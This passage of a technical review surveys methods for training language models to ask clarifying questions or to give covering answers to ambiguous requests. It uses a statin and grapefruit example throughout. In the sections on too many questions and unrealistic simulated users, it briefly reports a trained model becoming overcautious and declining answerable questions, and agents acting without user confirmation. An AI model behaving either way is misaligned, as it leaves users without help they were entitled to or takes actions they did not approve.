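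Asking also raised scores on questions that AmbigQA labels unambiguous, from 25.4 to 38.3 for Llama 2. Zhang and colleagues conclude that clarifying questions can help models find the right answer even when nothing is ambiguous. The simulated user was given the intended answer, so hints in its replies may also have raised the scores. The researchers threw out replies that contained the answer, but the remaining replies could still narrow down the possibilities.

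#### Choosing whether to ask

The models that could choose whether to ask did much worse than the ones that always asked. The Llama 2 version answered 44% of questions directly, and its choices matched the human labels of ambiguity 53.7% of the time. Random choices with the same share of direct answers matched 52.1% of the time, so the model had barely learned to tell ambiguous questions from clear ones.

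Zhang and colleagues' model did somewhat better on a more practical measure, which checks whether the model answers directly when the question is clear and its answer would be right. It scored 61.9%, compared with 55.4% for random choices. A separate model trained only to predict ambiguity matched the human labels more often, at 59.0%, but letting it decide when to ask produced a slightly lower F1 score. Zhang and colleagues think their model had learned to avoid asking questions whose replies it couldn't use.

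Their scoring would also teach a model to ask when a question isn't worth the burden on the user. In the earlier example of the Chinese letter, nine out of ten people want simplified characters. With one simulated user for each answer, a translation into simplified characters scores 0.5 and a question scores 1. With ten real annotators, the translation would score 0.9, but the question would still score higher because the method counts the burden of a question only when there is a tie. In this case, the decision rule favours translating into simplified characters and stating that assumption.

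The scoring also treats all mistakes alike. Telling someone on simvastatin that grapefruit juice is fine counts as one unsatisfied user, and so does needlessly telling someone on pravastatin to give it up, even though the first mistake is more dangerous.

#### Learning from a few examples

*Learning to Clarify* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2024) introduced a related method, ACT, which works with much less data. It starts from conversations in which each assistant turn is labeled "clarify" or "answer". If the model takes the wrong action during training, its reply becomes the rejected one in a pair. If it takes the right action, a simulated user continues the conversation, and the reply becomes the preferred one only if the final answer is good enough.

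A 7-billion-parameter model trained with ACT on 50 examples of questions about financial reports scored 82.2 out of 100 for choosing the right action, compared with 69.0 when it was trained only to imitate the examples. With 250 examples, the scores were 89.6 and 86.9. ACT is therefore most useful when examples are scarce, but it depends on the labels. If the dataset's builders labeled every mention of "statins" as needing a clarifying question, the model would learn to ask which statin the user meant even when the user asks about pregnancy, where the answer is the same for every statin checked earlier.

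### Hiding details and rewarding their recovery

In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, gets a numerical reward for each, and becomes more likely to repeat what earned high rewards. Training takes many thousands of practice conversations, too many to hold with real people, so researchers use simulated users.

Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, used this approach to train Qwen3-8B to find out what picture a user wants. The training works like this:

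1. Take a long description of a photograph and split it into separate details, each with a yes-or-no check such as "Is the car red?"
2. Hide between 1 and 15 of the details, and rewrite the rest as a short, natural request.
3. Let the assistant ask questions. A simulated user has the full description but answers only what the assistant asks.
4. Have the assistant write a complete description of the picture.
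5. Have another model check how many of the hidden details it contains.

The reward is the share of hidden details recovered:

reward = hidden details in the final description ÷ all hidden details

The assistant makes 32 attempts at each request, and training compares each attempt's score with the group's average. Details that are easy to guess therefore give an attempt little advantage. If the request mentions a beach, most attempts will include sand without asking about it, which raises the average as much as it raises each score. An attempt scores above the average only if its questions uncovered something that the others missed.

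#### Patient and impatient users

Pranav M R and colleagues trained one version of the assistant with a patient user, who answered every question, and another with an impatient user, who could stop at any point. The chance that the impatient user answers no more than *b* of *B* possible questions is:

P(stops by question *b*) = (*b*/*B*)^1.5

If the assistant can ask ten questions, there is about a 35% chance that this user answers five or fewer. The assistant can't see the limit, so the researchers hoped it would learn to ask the most valuable questions first.

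In tests with a patient user and one question for each hidden detail, the untrained assistant recovered 27.7% of the hidden details. The version trained with patient users recovered 78.2%, and the version trained with impatient users recovered 76.4%. Training improved the assistant's questions rather than its guesses, since the patient-trained version recovered only 13.6% when it couldn't ask anything, compared with 14.8% for the untrained one.

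Practice with impatient users didn't help in the way the researchers had hoped. In tests with impatient users, the assistant that had practiced with impatient users recovered 65.9% of the details, compared with 69.1% for the one that had practiced with patient users.

Both trained assistants tended to stop too early when they could decide how many questions to ask. They could ask up to two questions for each hidden detail but often asked fewer than one, and the share of details they recovered fell by 7 to 13 percentage points. This is probably because training fixed the number of questions in advance, so the assistants never practised deciding when to stop.

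Every training example also had at least one hidden detail, so the assistants learned what to ask without learning to recognise when a request was complete and needed no question. This training would not stop an assistant from replying to "What are statins?" with "Which statin do you mean?"

#### The study with people

Pranav M R and colleagues then tested the patient-trained assistant with 76 people in a preregistered study. They filed their plan before collecting the data, but later relaxed its exclusion rule slightly, which affected three participants. Each person did six rounds, for 456 in total. In each round, they saw a photograph, wrote a request for a matching image, and answered as many of the assistant's questions as they liked, up to 15. Half the rounds used the untrained assistant.

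| Average per round | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 4.90 | 2.81 |
| Words in questions and answers | 194.5 | 266.8 |
| Duration | 534 seconds | 440 seconds |
| Gain in the description's similarity to the reference | 0.0177 | 0.0350 |
| Gain in the image's similarity to the reference | 0.0085 | 0.0160 |

People who used the trained assistant answered about two fewer questions per round and finished sooner, and the result improved roughly twice as much. But they read and wrote more because the trained assistant's questions were about 21 words longer, so counting only the questions would underestimate their work.

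The gains in similarity are also small, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The researchers didn't establish whether people were more satisfied with the pictures.

These conditions favoured asking questions. Participants could look at the photograph the whole time, so they could nearly always find the answer, whereas a patient may not know which statin they take. Both assistants also kept asking until the participant stopped them. The study is good evidence that training with simulated users can produce better questions for real people, but it doesn't show that an assistant can learn when a question is needed.

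### Rewarding relevant questions that people can answer

Whether grapefruit juice affects a statin depends on whether the enzyme CYP3A4 breaks that statin down, but few patients could answer a question about the enzyme. It is better to ask what name is on the packet, because they can look.

In *Asking What Matters*, Vijayvargiya and colleagues included this consideration in the reward for CLARITI, an 8-billion-parameter model that questions users about software problems before a coding agent starts work. To design the reward, they first estimated which kinds of missing information did the most harm. Error messages and other evidence of what had gone wrong appeared to matter most, but the estimates were too uncertain for a firm ranking.

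They then compared questions that could be answered from the original problem report with questions that couldn't. The answerable ones tended to ask for something specific that a user could see, copy or do. For example, a user can answer "Which Python version?" but probably not "What is the optimal version?"

The final reward is the average of four scores:

- **Non-redundancy:** the share of questions whose answers aren't already in the request.
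- **Diversity:** the share of questions that aren't too similar to one another or to questions about other requests.
- **Answerability:** the share of questions whose answers appear in the full report.
- **Relevance:** the average importance of the information that the questions ask for.

The training applies these checks in order, and a set of questions that fails one gets no credit for the later ones. Without the first check, the model could easily earn rewards by asking questions that are relevant and answerable but useless, because it has already been told the answers. For example, if a user wrote that a build had failed with exit code 1, the model could ask "What exit code does the build return?"

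These are the results on 250 software problems with missing details:

| Who asked the questions | Problems solved | Average number of questions |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 22.4% | 0 |
| GPT-5 nano | 29.6% | 5.2 |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 |
| CLARITI | 36.8% | 3.0 |
| CLARITI trained without the relevance score | 32.0% | 2.2 |
| CLARITI trained without the answerability score | 24.4% | 2.5 |
| Nobody, but with the full report | 41.6% | 0 |

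CLARITI's questions led to 92 solved problems and GPT-5's to 89, but CLARITI asked 41% fewer questions. About 26% of its questions concerned errors, compared with 10% of GPT-5's. In one case where GPT-5 asked only questions that the user couldn't answer, CLARITI asked none.

Leaving out the answerability score removed nearly all the benefit. Vijayvargiya and colleagues conclude that unanswerable questions harm the agent's work by cluttering its context. But that can't be the whole explanation, because the share of answerable questions fell only from 37.3% to 34.1%, and GPT-5 nano's questions still helped with a share of 33.9%.

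Even with the full reward, nearly two-thirds of CLARITI's questions had no answer in the original report. That would put *q*, the chance of no usable reply in the decision rule, above 0.6 for a typical question. Real users may answer more of them, since they often know things they didn't write down, or fewer, if they have forgotten what they wrote.

### Rewarding information gain

The reward that Deng and colleagues used for the question-asking model they added to tool-using agents measures how much a question and its reply help the model predict what the user wants:

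reward = log P(goal | conversation, question, reply) − log P(goal | conversation)

The goal is a written statement of what the user actually wants, which the training program has but the agent doesn't. The researchers average each term over the statement's words, or parts of words, so that longer goals don't count for more.

In a simplified example, the model gives a probability of 0.2 to the user's true goal, advice about simvastatin. It asks which statin the user takes, and after the reply the probability is 0.9. The reward is ln 0.9 − ln 0.2 = 1.50. If the reply left the probability at 0.2, the reward would be 0. If the exchange was distracting and lowered the probability to 0.1, the reward would be −0.69. The reward for not asking is always 0, so training favors not asking when a question would probably distract the model.

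Training with a simulated user only works if that user isn't too helpful. If it reveals everything in response to "Can you tell me more?", the model can earn a high reward by always asking that. Deng and colleagues therefore used a simulated user that gave details of the task only when the question was specific and relevant.

Qwen3-1.7B, a small model, was trained on retail tasks such as changing an order, then tested on retail and airline tasks. Averaged over five agents, success rose from 22.8% to 24.2% on retail tasks and from 24.5% to 29.9% on airline tasks. It is encouraging that the skill carried over to a new domain, but with only 50 airline tasks, the gain there is fewer than three extra successes per agent.

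When the researchers rewarded questions based on another model's judgment of their quality, rather than on information gain, one agent did just as well on retail tasks. But the quality-based reward transferred badly to airline tasks, where the agent succeeded 8.0% of the time, compared with 17.3% with the information-gain reward and 14.3% with no questions.

However, this reward measures information gain rather than value of information. Like the entropy score in INTENT-SIM, it favours asking whether a user takes pravastatin or rosuvastatin, even when the advice is the same for both. Zhang and colleagues' method avoids this problem because it scores the final answer, so a question that doesn't improve the answer can score no higher than answering directly.

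### Telling the model how much a question matters

A driver who uses a voice assistant may prefer a short question to a long list, while someone at a desk may prefer the list. Berant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play*, trained one model to adapt to both. The prompt includes two penalties, α for each question and β for each word of the final answer, and the model learns to maximise:

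reward = accuracy − α × number of questions − β × number of words

Accuracy ranges from 0 to 100. The penalties serve much the same purpose as *c* and *d* in the decision rule. The model can guess, ask, or answer for several interpretations of the request.

One test question is how many national basketball championships Louisville has, where "Louisville" could mean the men's or the women's team. Suppose that answering for both adds 10 words and raises expected accuracy by 30 points. If β is 0.7, the extra words lose 7 points, so the longer answer is worthwhile. If β is 5, they lose 50 points, and the model would do better to ask if α is below the 30 points that asking could gain.

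The researchers trained Gemma 2 9B on practice conversations with a simulated user. For each request, they found the sequence of actions with the highest average reward across all readings of the request, because a guess can earn a high reward on a single reading by luck. They then trained the model on the best conversations that used that sequence.

As the penalty for asking, α, rose from 0 to 20, the share of conversations in which the trained model asked fell from 55% to 18%. Simply describing the penalties to a stronger model worked less well. Gemini 2.5 Flash asked more as the penalty rose, going from 24% to 50%. Gemini 3 Flash asked less, going from 34% to 22%, but it still answered several interpretations of the request in 58% of conversations when the penalty on words was highest.

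This is the closest of these methods to the decision rule, but it has no equivalent of *L*, the harm from an unnoticed error. It also treats all readings as equally likely during training. Somebody has to set α and β, though Berant and colleagues suggest that an assistant could eventually infer these values from a user's behaviour.

### What each method rewards

| Method | What earns a reward | What the models practised on | A likely mistake |
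|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Simulated users getting the answers they wanted | Trivia questions | Asking when one reading is far likelier than the rest |
| ACT | Taking the labelled action and reaching a good answer | Financial reports, reading passages and database queries | Repeating the dataset's errors about when to ask |
| Pranav M R and colleagues | Recovering hidden details | Descriptions of photographs | Stopping too early, or asking when nothing is missing |
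| CLARITI | Questions that are new, varied, answerable and relevant | Software problems | Asking for the wrong kind of information outside software |
| Deng and colleagues | Predicting the user's goal better | Retail tasks | Asking for facts that don't change the answer |
| Berant and colleagues | Accuracy, minus penalties for questions and words | Trivia questions and financial reports | Taking too much risk when an error is harmful |

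#### Unrealistic simulated users

All six methods use simulated users in training, testing or both. A simulated user is often a language model told to play the part. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) cites a growing body of work showing that such models are poor substitutes for people because their messages are predictable, cooperative and well structured. An assistant trained with them may come to expect a clear answer to every question. It would then learn too low a value of *q* in the decision rule and ask too readily.

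*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 real people on 165 tasks. The simulated users gave more positive feedback than the real people did. More capable models didn't necessarily simulate users more realistically, so better general-purpose models may not fix the problem.

In the picture study, the simulated users' impatience depended only on how many questions they had answered, but the real participants stopped sooner with the better assistant. Pranav M R and colleagues suggest that people stop once they feel they have said enough, and that future simulated users should do the same.

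Some researchers now train the simulated users as well. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, reward a simulated user when a judge model finds its message hard to distinguish from the real person's. *MIMESIS* (2026) trains on real conversations, some of which include people's own explanations of why they wrote each message. Those explanations could help with clarification, since an ordinary chat log doesn't show whether a person ignored a question because they didn't know the answer or because they were annoyed.

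Training assistants with more realistic users doesn't necessarily make them more careful. *Not Every User Says It All* (2026) trained tool-using agents for users who describe their needs less completely. The researchers observed agents acting without confirmation after training, and they warn that this could harm the people the training was meant to help.

#### Too many questions

A reward that counts only what a question uncovers does little to limit how many questions a model asks. *One More Turn, Less Regret* (2026) tested how well existing models balance success against the burden of extra turns. K2-Think V2 had a relatively high success rate, but its overall score was strongly negative because it took so many turns. GPT-4.1, which has no separate reasoning mode, ranked second, behind Gemini 3.1 Pro.

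Extra questions can also make the answer worse. When Deng and colleagues raised the maximum number of questions the agent could ask, average success rose from about 15% to over 21%, then levelled off or fell. They think the extra conversation distracted the agent.

*Abstain-R1* (2026) trained a model to decline questions it couldn't answer and explain what was missing. Without a penalty for declining answerable questions, the model became much too cautious, and its accuracy on those questions dropped sharply. Adding the penalty corrected this but made the model slightly worse at handling unanswerable questions. This suggests that an assistant trained to ask clarifying questions would need a similar penalty for asking unnecessary ones, and enough complete requests in its training for the penalty to have an effect.

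#### New domains

The move from retail to airlines is the clearest test of transfer among these methods, but both domains involve customer service. CLARITI's developers trained and tested it on different software projects, but the importance scores that guide its questions come only from software. Knowing that error messages matter most doesn't help an assistant decide what to ask about medicines. To apply the method to medicines, researchers would have to measure again which missing facts change the advice.

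*Let Me Clarify* (2026) points out that when a user asks for something subjective, there is no ground truth to validate a clarification. Clarifications of underspecified categories are easier to check, because the drug a person takes and the country they work in are matters of fact.

### Have researchers trained models on underspecified categories?

None of these studies tested underspecified categories separately. A few AmbigQA questions name one, such as those about football and the Louisville basketball teams, but the dataset mixes them with other kinds of ambiguity, and the studies that used it don't report separate scores for them. In the software and picture experiments, the request usually omits a fact, such as an error message or the colour of a car, without naming a category in its place.

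The difference could matter in training. When a request for a picture of a car doesn't mention a colour, the gap is fairly easy to see. In a request about "statins", the category fills the place where the drug's name should be, so the request looks complete.

Researchers could fairly easily adapt the method of hiding details to underspecified categories. They could start with "Can I drink grapefruit juice with simvastatin?", replace "simvastatin" with "statins", and give the drug's name only to the simulated user. The reward would depend on whether the final advice was right for simvastatin, with a larger penalty for dangerous errors than for unnecessary caution. It would also have to credit answers that state an assumption or cover the different statins, or the model would learn to ask even when a three-line list would be enough.

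The training set would need questions whose answer is the same for every member of the category, such as one about taking statins during pregnancy, so that the model also learns when not to ask. Some simulated users shouldn't know which drug they take. Researchers could test the model on questions about notice periods to find out whether it has learned a general skill or just a list of drugs.

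## How can one answer cover every member?

A covering answer has to be useful to people who mean different things. Search engines and Wikipedia dealt with a similar problem long before chatbots, because they weren't built to ask people what they meant. Their methods help an assistant decide which members to include and when to lead with one.

### Search results

Someone who searches for "Flash" might want the Adobe Flash player, the adventure hero Flash Gordon or a British village. Agrawal, Gollapudi and colleagues (2009), in *Diversifying Search Results*, looked for the set of results most likely to contain something useful, whichever of these the person meant. They maximise this probability:

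P(user finds something useful) = Σₘ P(*m*) × [1 − Πₖ (1 − V(*k*, *m*))]

P(*m*) is the probability that the user has meaning *m* in mind, and V(*k*, *m*) is the probability that page *k* satisfies a user with that meaning in mind. The product is the probability that no page on the list satisfies that user.

A simpler method, which gives each meaning a share of the results equal to its share of users, can include too many results for a common meaning. If 60% of people mean the Adobe player, it would get six results out of ten, but five of them would add little because the official Adobe site will satisfy most of those people by itself.

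In the paper's numerical example, 70% of users mean A and 30% mean B. The best page about A satisfies half of the people who want A, the next best satisfies 20%, and the rest satisfy 15% or fewer. Three pages about B each satisfy 33% of the people who want B. The algorithm fills five slots by repeatedly adding the page with the largest gain:

| Slot | Page added | Gain | Total so far |
|---|---|---|---|
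| 1 | Best page about A | 0.70 × 0.50 = 0.350 | 0.350 |
| 2 | A page about B | 0.30 × 0.33 = 0.099 | 0.449 |
| 3 | Second-best page about A | 0.35 × 0.20 = 0.070 | 0.519 |
| 4 | A page about B | 0.20 × 0.33 = 0.066 | 0.585 |
| 5 | A page about B | 0.13 × 0.33 = 0.044 | 0.630 |

The first number in each gain is the probability that the user wants that meaning and hasn't found anything useful yet. It falls with each page added about that meaning, which is why the less common meaning gets three of the five slots. Five pages about A would satisfy only 49% of users, compared with 63% for this mix.

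Agrawal and colleagues tested the algorithm on about 900 real searches, where it beat three commercial search engines. That test favoured the algorithm, because the scoring used the same estimates of what people meant as the algorithm did. When people judged the results of 200 searches instead, the score for the top five results rose only from 0.860 to 0.869. These people also disagreed about the meaning of more than 70% of the searches, although the researchers had picked searches with at least three meanings.

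One line of a covering answer usually answers the question for everyone it applies to, so V is close to 1 and a second line for the same member adds almost nothing. The assistant can start with the most likely members and stop when another line would help too few users to justify the extra reading. With the reading penalty of 0.03 used for statins in the decision rule, a separate line is worthwhile for any drug that more than about 3% of users take.

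Like the search formula, this reasoning doesn't account for harm. A Flash Gordon fan who finds nothing can search again, but a patient whose drug is missing from the answer might follow the advice for a different drug.

### Wikipedia's rules

On Wikipedia, "Mercury" leads to a disambiguation page, which lists the planet, the element, the god and other meanings. "Rice" leads straight to an article about the grain, with a note at the top (a "hatnote") that links to the other meanings. A disambiguation page works much like a clarifying question that lists the options, while a hatnote lets readers see that one meaning was assumed.

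Readers go straight to an article if it covers the term's "primary topic". Wikipedia's disambiguation guideline gives editors two main criteria for choosing one:

- Usage: readers who search for the term are much more likely to want this topic than any other, and more likely to want it than all the others combined.
- Long-term significance: the topic has much more lasting importance and educational value than any other with that name.

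These can conflict, as they do for Apple the company and apple the fruit, and editors then settle the matter by discussion.

Under Wikipedia's broad-concept article guideline, a term whose meanings are all examples of one broad concept should lead to an article about that concept, rather than to a primary topic or a list. "Supreme court", for example, should lead to an article that explains what such courts have in common and mentions those of particular countries along the way. Linguists make a similar distinction between ambiguous words, such as "bank", and general ones, such as "statins".

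The word "Chinese" alone leads to a disambiguation page because it could refer to people, languages or food, and none of these is clearly the main meaning. The Chinese languages are related, so they get a broad-concept article.

"Translate this into Chinese" needs a primary topic, since an article about the languages wouldn't help the user write a letter. In the earlier example, 90% of users wanted simplified characters, which easily meets the usage criterion. The assistant should translate into simplified characters and add the equivalent of a hatnote, such as "This is for readers in mainland China. I can also write it for Taiwan." Long-term significance shouldn't affect the choice, because the longer history of traditional characters doesn't help a customer in Shanghai read the letter.

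Wikipedia's usage criterion requires a probability above 0.5, close to the 0.58 at which the decision rule switched from two versions of the letter to one. But Wikipedia's threshold doesn't change with the stakes. A fixed threshold makes sense for an encyclopedia, where a reader who lands on the wrong page needs only another click or two, but less sense for a factory safety notice.

The guideline also warns editors against choosing whatever comes to mind first. An American might think of Birmingham, Alabama, but the English city is the primary topic and its article gets far more readers. Editors can check their intuitions against traffic statistics. Developers could similarly check a model's default members against the ones users actually wanted.

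### Long answers and labelled answers

Early research on answers that cover every meaning of a question aimed for a paragraph. In *ASQA*, Stelmakh, Luan and colleagues (2022) collected answers averaging about 65 words to 6,316 ambiguous questions from AmbigQA. They thought a bare list might not satisfy a user who didn't know why the question had several answers. If someone asks who ruled France in 1830, for instance, explaining that a revolution replaced one ruler with another is more helpful than just giving two names.

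One way to test any answer meant to cover every member is to check whether a reader can answer each specific version of the question from that answer alone. In a comparison on 45 questions, answers by trained writers who were shown the specific versions passed for 94% of them. Answers by the best language model tested, which predates modern assistants, passed for only 28%.

Answers with more information weren't necessarily better. One system returned a Wikipedia passage, about 197 words on average, which answered 36% of the versions. A model that wrote about 63 words answered 26%, yet the judges' overall impressions of the two were similar.

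In *CondAmbigQA*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) criticised ASQA's answers as often too complex and repetitive. Their dataset of 200 questions pairs each answer with supporting sources and a condition that makes it correct, such as a time period. Models that worked out the conditions before answering did 20% better, and they gained another 5% when the researchers supplied the conditions. This suggests that an assistant should identify the members before answering for each one, rather than add exceptions to an answer it has already written.

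### Training a model to cover every reading

Saparina and Lapata (2025), in *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, trained a model to write such lists. Their method, IntentRL, has the model reason about what the user might mean, then write up to five interpretations, each followed by its answer. If the request is clear, the model should give just one interpretation and its answer.

They used reinforcement learning with a different reward for each kind of request:

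- ambiguous request: reward = correct answers found ÷ all correct answers (recall)
- clear request: reward = correct answers found ÷ all answers given (precision)

The grapefruit question has three correct answers: "avoid it", "one or two small glasses a day" and "no restriction". A model that gives two of them gets a reward of 2/3, and one that gives all three gets 1. If the user names simvastatin, a model that answers only "avoid it" gets a reward of 1, but adding two unnecessary answers reduces it to 1/3.

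These rewards have a gap because recall doesn't penalise wrong extra answers. A model that adds "only in the morning" to the three correct answers still gets 1. Recall also doesn't penalise giving pravastatin and rosuvastatin separate lines with the same answer, though the repeat doesn't raise the score.

An advantage of this method is that its training data needs only the correct answers, not written interpretations or clarifying questions. Such data is fairly easy to get, for example from questions that several people answered differently.

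#### The tests

Saparina and Lapata trained Qwen3 4B, a small model, separately on two datasets. Abg-CoQA contains questions about a passage of text, such as "What other state ruled it?" when several states had ruled Silesia. Ambrosia contains requests to search a database, such as "Show horror films and thrillers with a 20M budget", where the budget might apply to both genres or only to thrillers. The model has to write each search in SQL, a database language. Ambiguous requests in both datasets have just over two correct answers on average.

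A third dataset, AmbiQT, tested whether the model trained on Ambrosia could handle unfamiliar databases. In the table, full coverage is the share of ambiguous requests for which a model found every correct answer. Precision is the share of a model's answers that were correct, measured on clear requests.

| Model | Full coverage, passages | Full coverage, databases | Full coverage, unfamiliar databases | Precision on clear requests, passages | Precision on clear requests, databases |
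|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, told to list readings | 45.5% | 3.8% | 9.3% | 40.6% | 18.8% |
| Qwen3 235B, told to list readings | 45.5% | 18.3% | 38.2% | 42.1% | 57.8% |
| GPT-5.4 at high effort, told to list readings | not tested | 16.0% | not tested | not tested | 53.8% |
| Qwen3 4B, trained to imitate examples | 20.3% | 58.8% | 9.1% | 70.6% | 74.7% |
| Qwen3 4B with IntentRL | 61.0% | 74.1% | 49.1% | 40.7% | 74.7% |

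IntentRL had the best coverage on all three datasets. Saparina and Lapata added a comparison with GPT-5.4 in a revised version of the paper, but IntentRL's lead there probably overstates the method's benefit, because the small model had been trained on the same dataset. Training it to imitate examples from that dataset was enough to raise its coverage from 3.8% to 58.8%. The unfamiliar databases are a fairer test, and on those the imitating model did badly, while IntentRL still beat a model almost 60 times its size.

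IntentRL is weak on clear questions about passages, where nearly 60% of its answers were unnecessary or wrong. Saparina and Lapata argue that, when safety matters, listing too many plausible readings is better than silently choosing one that may be wrong. That is reasonable if the extra lines are true and labeled, since the user only has to skip them. But an assistant that always did this would bury many simple answers.

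Full coverage depended heavily on the mix of training examples. Saparina and Lapata used three ambiguous requests for every clear one. When they kept the original mix, in which clear requests were far more common, full coverage fell to 15.5% for passages and 9.2% for databases, because the model had learned to give just one answer most of the time.

Running an untrained model repeatedly worked less well than training it. Ten separate attempts by the untrained Qwen3 4B together found every answer for 18.7% of the ambiguous passage questions and none of the database requests, because the model kept interpreting each one the same way.

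Saparina and Lapata also compared listing with asking. They had the trained model ask an open question and used a larger model to simulate the users' replies. Full coverage was 55.3% for passages and 63.4% for databases, lower than when the model listed the answers. Some questions were about the wrong ambiguity, and some simulated users left out possible replies. But the model hadn't been trained to ask, so the comparison isn't strong evidence against asking.

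#### Do the labels match the answers?

A list of answers is useful only if people can tell which one applies to them. For example, "Avoid it, one or two small glasses, or no restriction" contains every correct answer about grapefruit juice but gives readers no way to choose among them.

Saparina and Lapata therefore had three people check the labels for 30 ambiguous requests from each of the two training datasets, a total of 172 pairs of readings and answers. The checkers judged whether each reading supported or explained its answer, even if the answer was wrong. They said yes in 90.0% of judgements for passages and 91.7% for databases.

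This shows that the labels usually fit, but not that the answers were correct or that people liked the format. Among the failures, some readings just reworded the question, and some database searches didn't match their labels. The model also sometimes wrote "The question is ambiguous" as a reading and "Unknown" as its answer.

### A covering answer about statins

For a UK patient, a good covering answer to the grapefruit question might be:

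> It depends on which statin you take. The name is on the packet.
>
> - Simvastatin: no grapefruit juice.
> - Atorvastatin: no more than one or two small glasses a day.
> - Pravastatin, rosuvastatin or fluvastatin: grapefruit juice is fine.
>
> If yours isn't listed or you aren't sure, it's best to avoid the juice until you've asked a pharmacist.

To cover every statin in one answer, an assistant would find the answer for each drug, group drugs with the same answer on one line, and label each line with names patients can find on the packet. Less common statins are easy to add, since lovastatin can go on the simvastatin line and pitavastatin on the last line.

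The order of the advice matters because some people stop reading early. Simvastatin should come first, even though atorvastatin is probably the most likely drug, since it was the most prescribed drug in England in 2017, according to HuffPost UK. A patient on simvastatin who reads only the atorvastatin advice, "one or two small glasses", could come to harm, while a patient on atorvastatin who reads only "avoid grapefruit juice" would just give up the juice unnecessarily.

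The number of lines the answer needs depends partly on the source. Patient.info's *Can I take Statins and Grapefruit together?* tells people on atorvastatin to avoid grapefruit entirely, whereas according to NHS advice quoted by HuffPost UK, the interaction occurs at more than 1.2 litres of juice a day. An assistant that followed Patient.info could merge the first two lines, but it would then be telling everyone on atorvastatin to give up a drink that the NHS allows. Merging them makes more sense if the user has already mentioned drinking a pint every morning, because that is too much for atorvastatin under the current NHS advice as well.

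Compare the covering answer with this hedge:

> Whether you can drink grapefruit juice depends partly on which statin you take, your dose, how much juice you drink and your overall health. Your doctor can advise you.

By ASQA's test, the hedge fails for all five drugs, though it is true and might look more careful because it mentions more factors. A patient who knows they take pravastatin still can't tell whether they can drink the juice. Mentioning a factor helps only if the answer also explains what difference it makes.

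### When covering doesn't work

#### Too many different answers

Stelmakh and colleagues left out questions with more than six readings, though some questions had as many as 46. Saparina and Lapata set the limit at five and suggest that clarifying questions may be better for requests with more. About 7% of the questions in AmbigQA have more than five readings.

It makes more sense to limit the number of different answers than the number of members. Seven statins need only three lines because some of them share an answer. Notice periods vary so much by country that they can hardly be grouped, so the assistant has to ask which country the user means unless the context leaves only a few possibilities.

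#### Outputs that have to be single

Covering both Chinese scripts usually means writing two translations. A person can choose between the two files if the labels name the intended readers, as in "for Taiwan", but a program that expects one file can't.

Database searches raise the same problem. Saparina and Lapata point out that two readings may need different table structures, in which case there is no natural way to combine them. An assistant can still write a separate search for each reading, because running both usually does no harm.

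Actions are harder to cover. The agent in Berlin can't email the new designer both a German contract and an American one. It can show the manager both options before it sends anything, but that is a clarifying question with the possible results attached. Saparina and Lapata think the best approach in practice is probably a mixture of this kind, where users can choose from a list or type something else if nothing on it fits.

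#### Spoken replies

The 52-word statin answer above takes about 20 seconds to say at 150 words a minute. A reader can skip to the right drug, but a listener has to wait for it and remember what came with it. Stelmakh and colleagues describe another dataset whose answers could be read aloud by a smart assistant and average just under 15 words.

A spoken version could be "Avoid it with simvastatin, limit it with atorvastatin, and don't worry with pravastatin, rosuvastatin or fluvastatin." That is nearly short enough, but the drug names sound alike and the listener can't check them. Asking "Which statin do you take?" is probably better if the listener knows.

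#### Members the model doesn't know

Tang and colleagues found that a model may be able to give only some of the correct answers, so its list can look complete when it isn't.

The most dangerous line is therefore one that permits everything not already listed. If a model has overlooked lovastatin and writes "all other statins: no restriction", a patient on lovastatin will think it is safe to drink grapefruit juice. If the line names pravastatin, rosuvastatin and fluvastatin instead, that patient can see that their drug is missing.

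## How do users respond to being asked?

Most of the training and testing described so far used simulated users, who rarely get bored or annoyed. Real people generally like good clarifying questions and dislike bad ones. They may also check an answer less carefully after an assistant asks them a question.

### Good and bad questions in web search

Zou, Sun and colleagues, in *Asking Clarifying Questions*, had 89 people look up topics on a search engine, such as the city of Bellevue, Washington, before a holiday there. Some people saw an ordinary results page. Others also saw a clarifying question above the results, with up to five answers they could click. The researchers wrote questions of three qualities:

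- good: "Which Bellevue are you interested in?", with five places to choose from
- middling: "Do you need information about Bellevue in Nebraska?", with "Yes" and "No, Bellevue in Washington"
- poor: "What would you like to know about Bellevue Hospital Center in New York?"

People clicked an answer to about 63% of the good questions, 66% of the middling ones and 26% of the poor ones. These are the averages per search session:

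| Questions shown | Satisfaction, out of 5 | Relevant pages found | Time | Relevant pages per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.33 | 1.86 | 67 seconds | 1.7 |
| Only poor ones, after some searches | 3.00 | 2.17 | 69 seconds | 1.9 |
| Only middling ones, after some searches | 3.63 | 1.58 | 56 seconds | 1.7 |
| Only good ones, after some searches | 3.65 | 2.96 | 90 seconds | 2.0 |
| One after every search, including a good one | 3.32 | 2.47 | 109 seconds | 1.4 |

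People who saw only good questions were the most satisfied and found the most relevant pages. People who saw a question after every search were no more satisfied than people who saw none, and they found relevant pages more slowly. But Zou and colleagues don't mark any of these differences from the group that saw no questions as statistically significant, and the study used only four search topics.

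The researchers also conclude that a good question can make up for an earlier poor one, but it may improve engagement without restoring satisfaction. After a poor question, people clicked on 61% of good questions and 12% of poor ones. Their satisfaction averaged 3.04 in sessions where a good question followed a poor one and 2.97 where another poor one did. When a good question came first, satisfaction was about 3.3 whatever followed.

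*Users Meet Clarifying Questions* (2023), a larger user study, also found that good questions improved people's performance and satisfaction. In that study, however, both poor and middling questions did harm, and the researchers suggest that people may be better off with no question than a middling one.

People seem to want help when they ask for a comparison without saying what matters to them. In *A User Study on Clarifying Comparative Questions* (2022), 70% of participants found clarification useful for requests such as "Which is better, Bali or Phuket?" and "What is the best antibiotic?" The antibiotic request is similar to the one about statins, but to answer it the assistant has to know what the drug is for as well as the names of the drugs.

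#### What people click on

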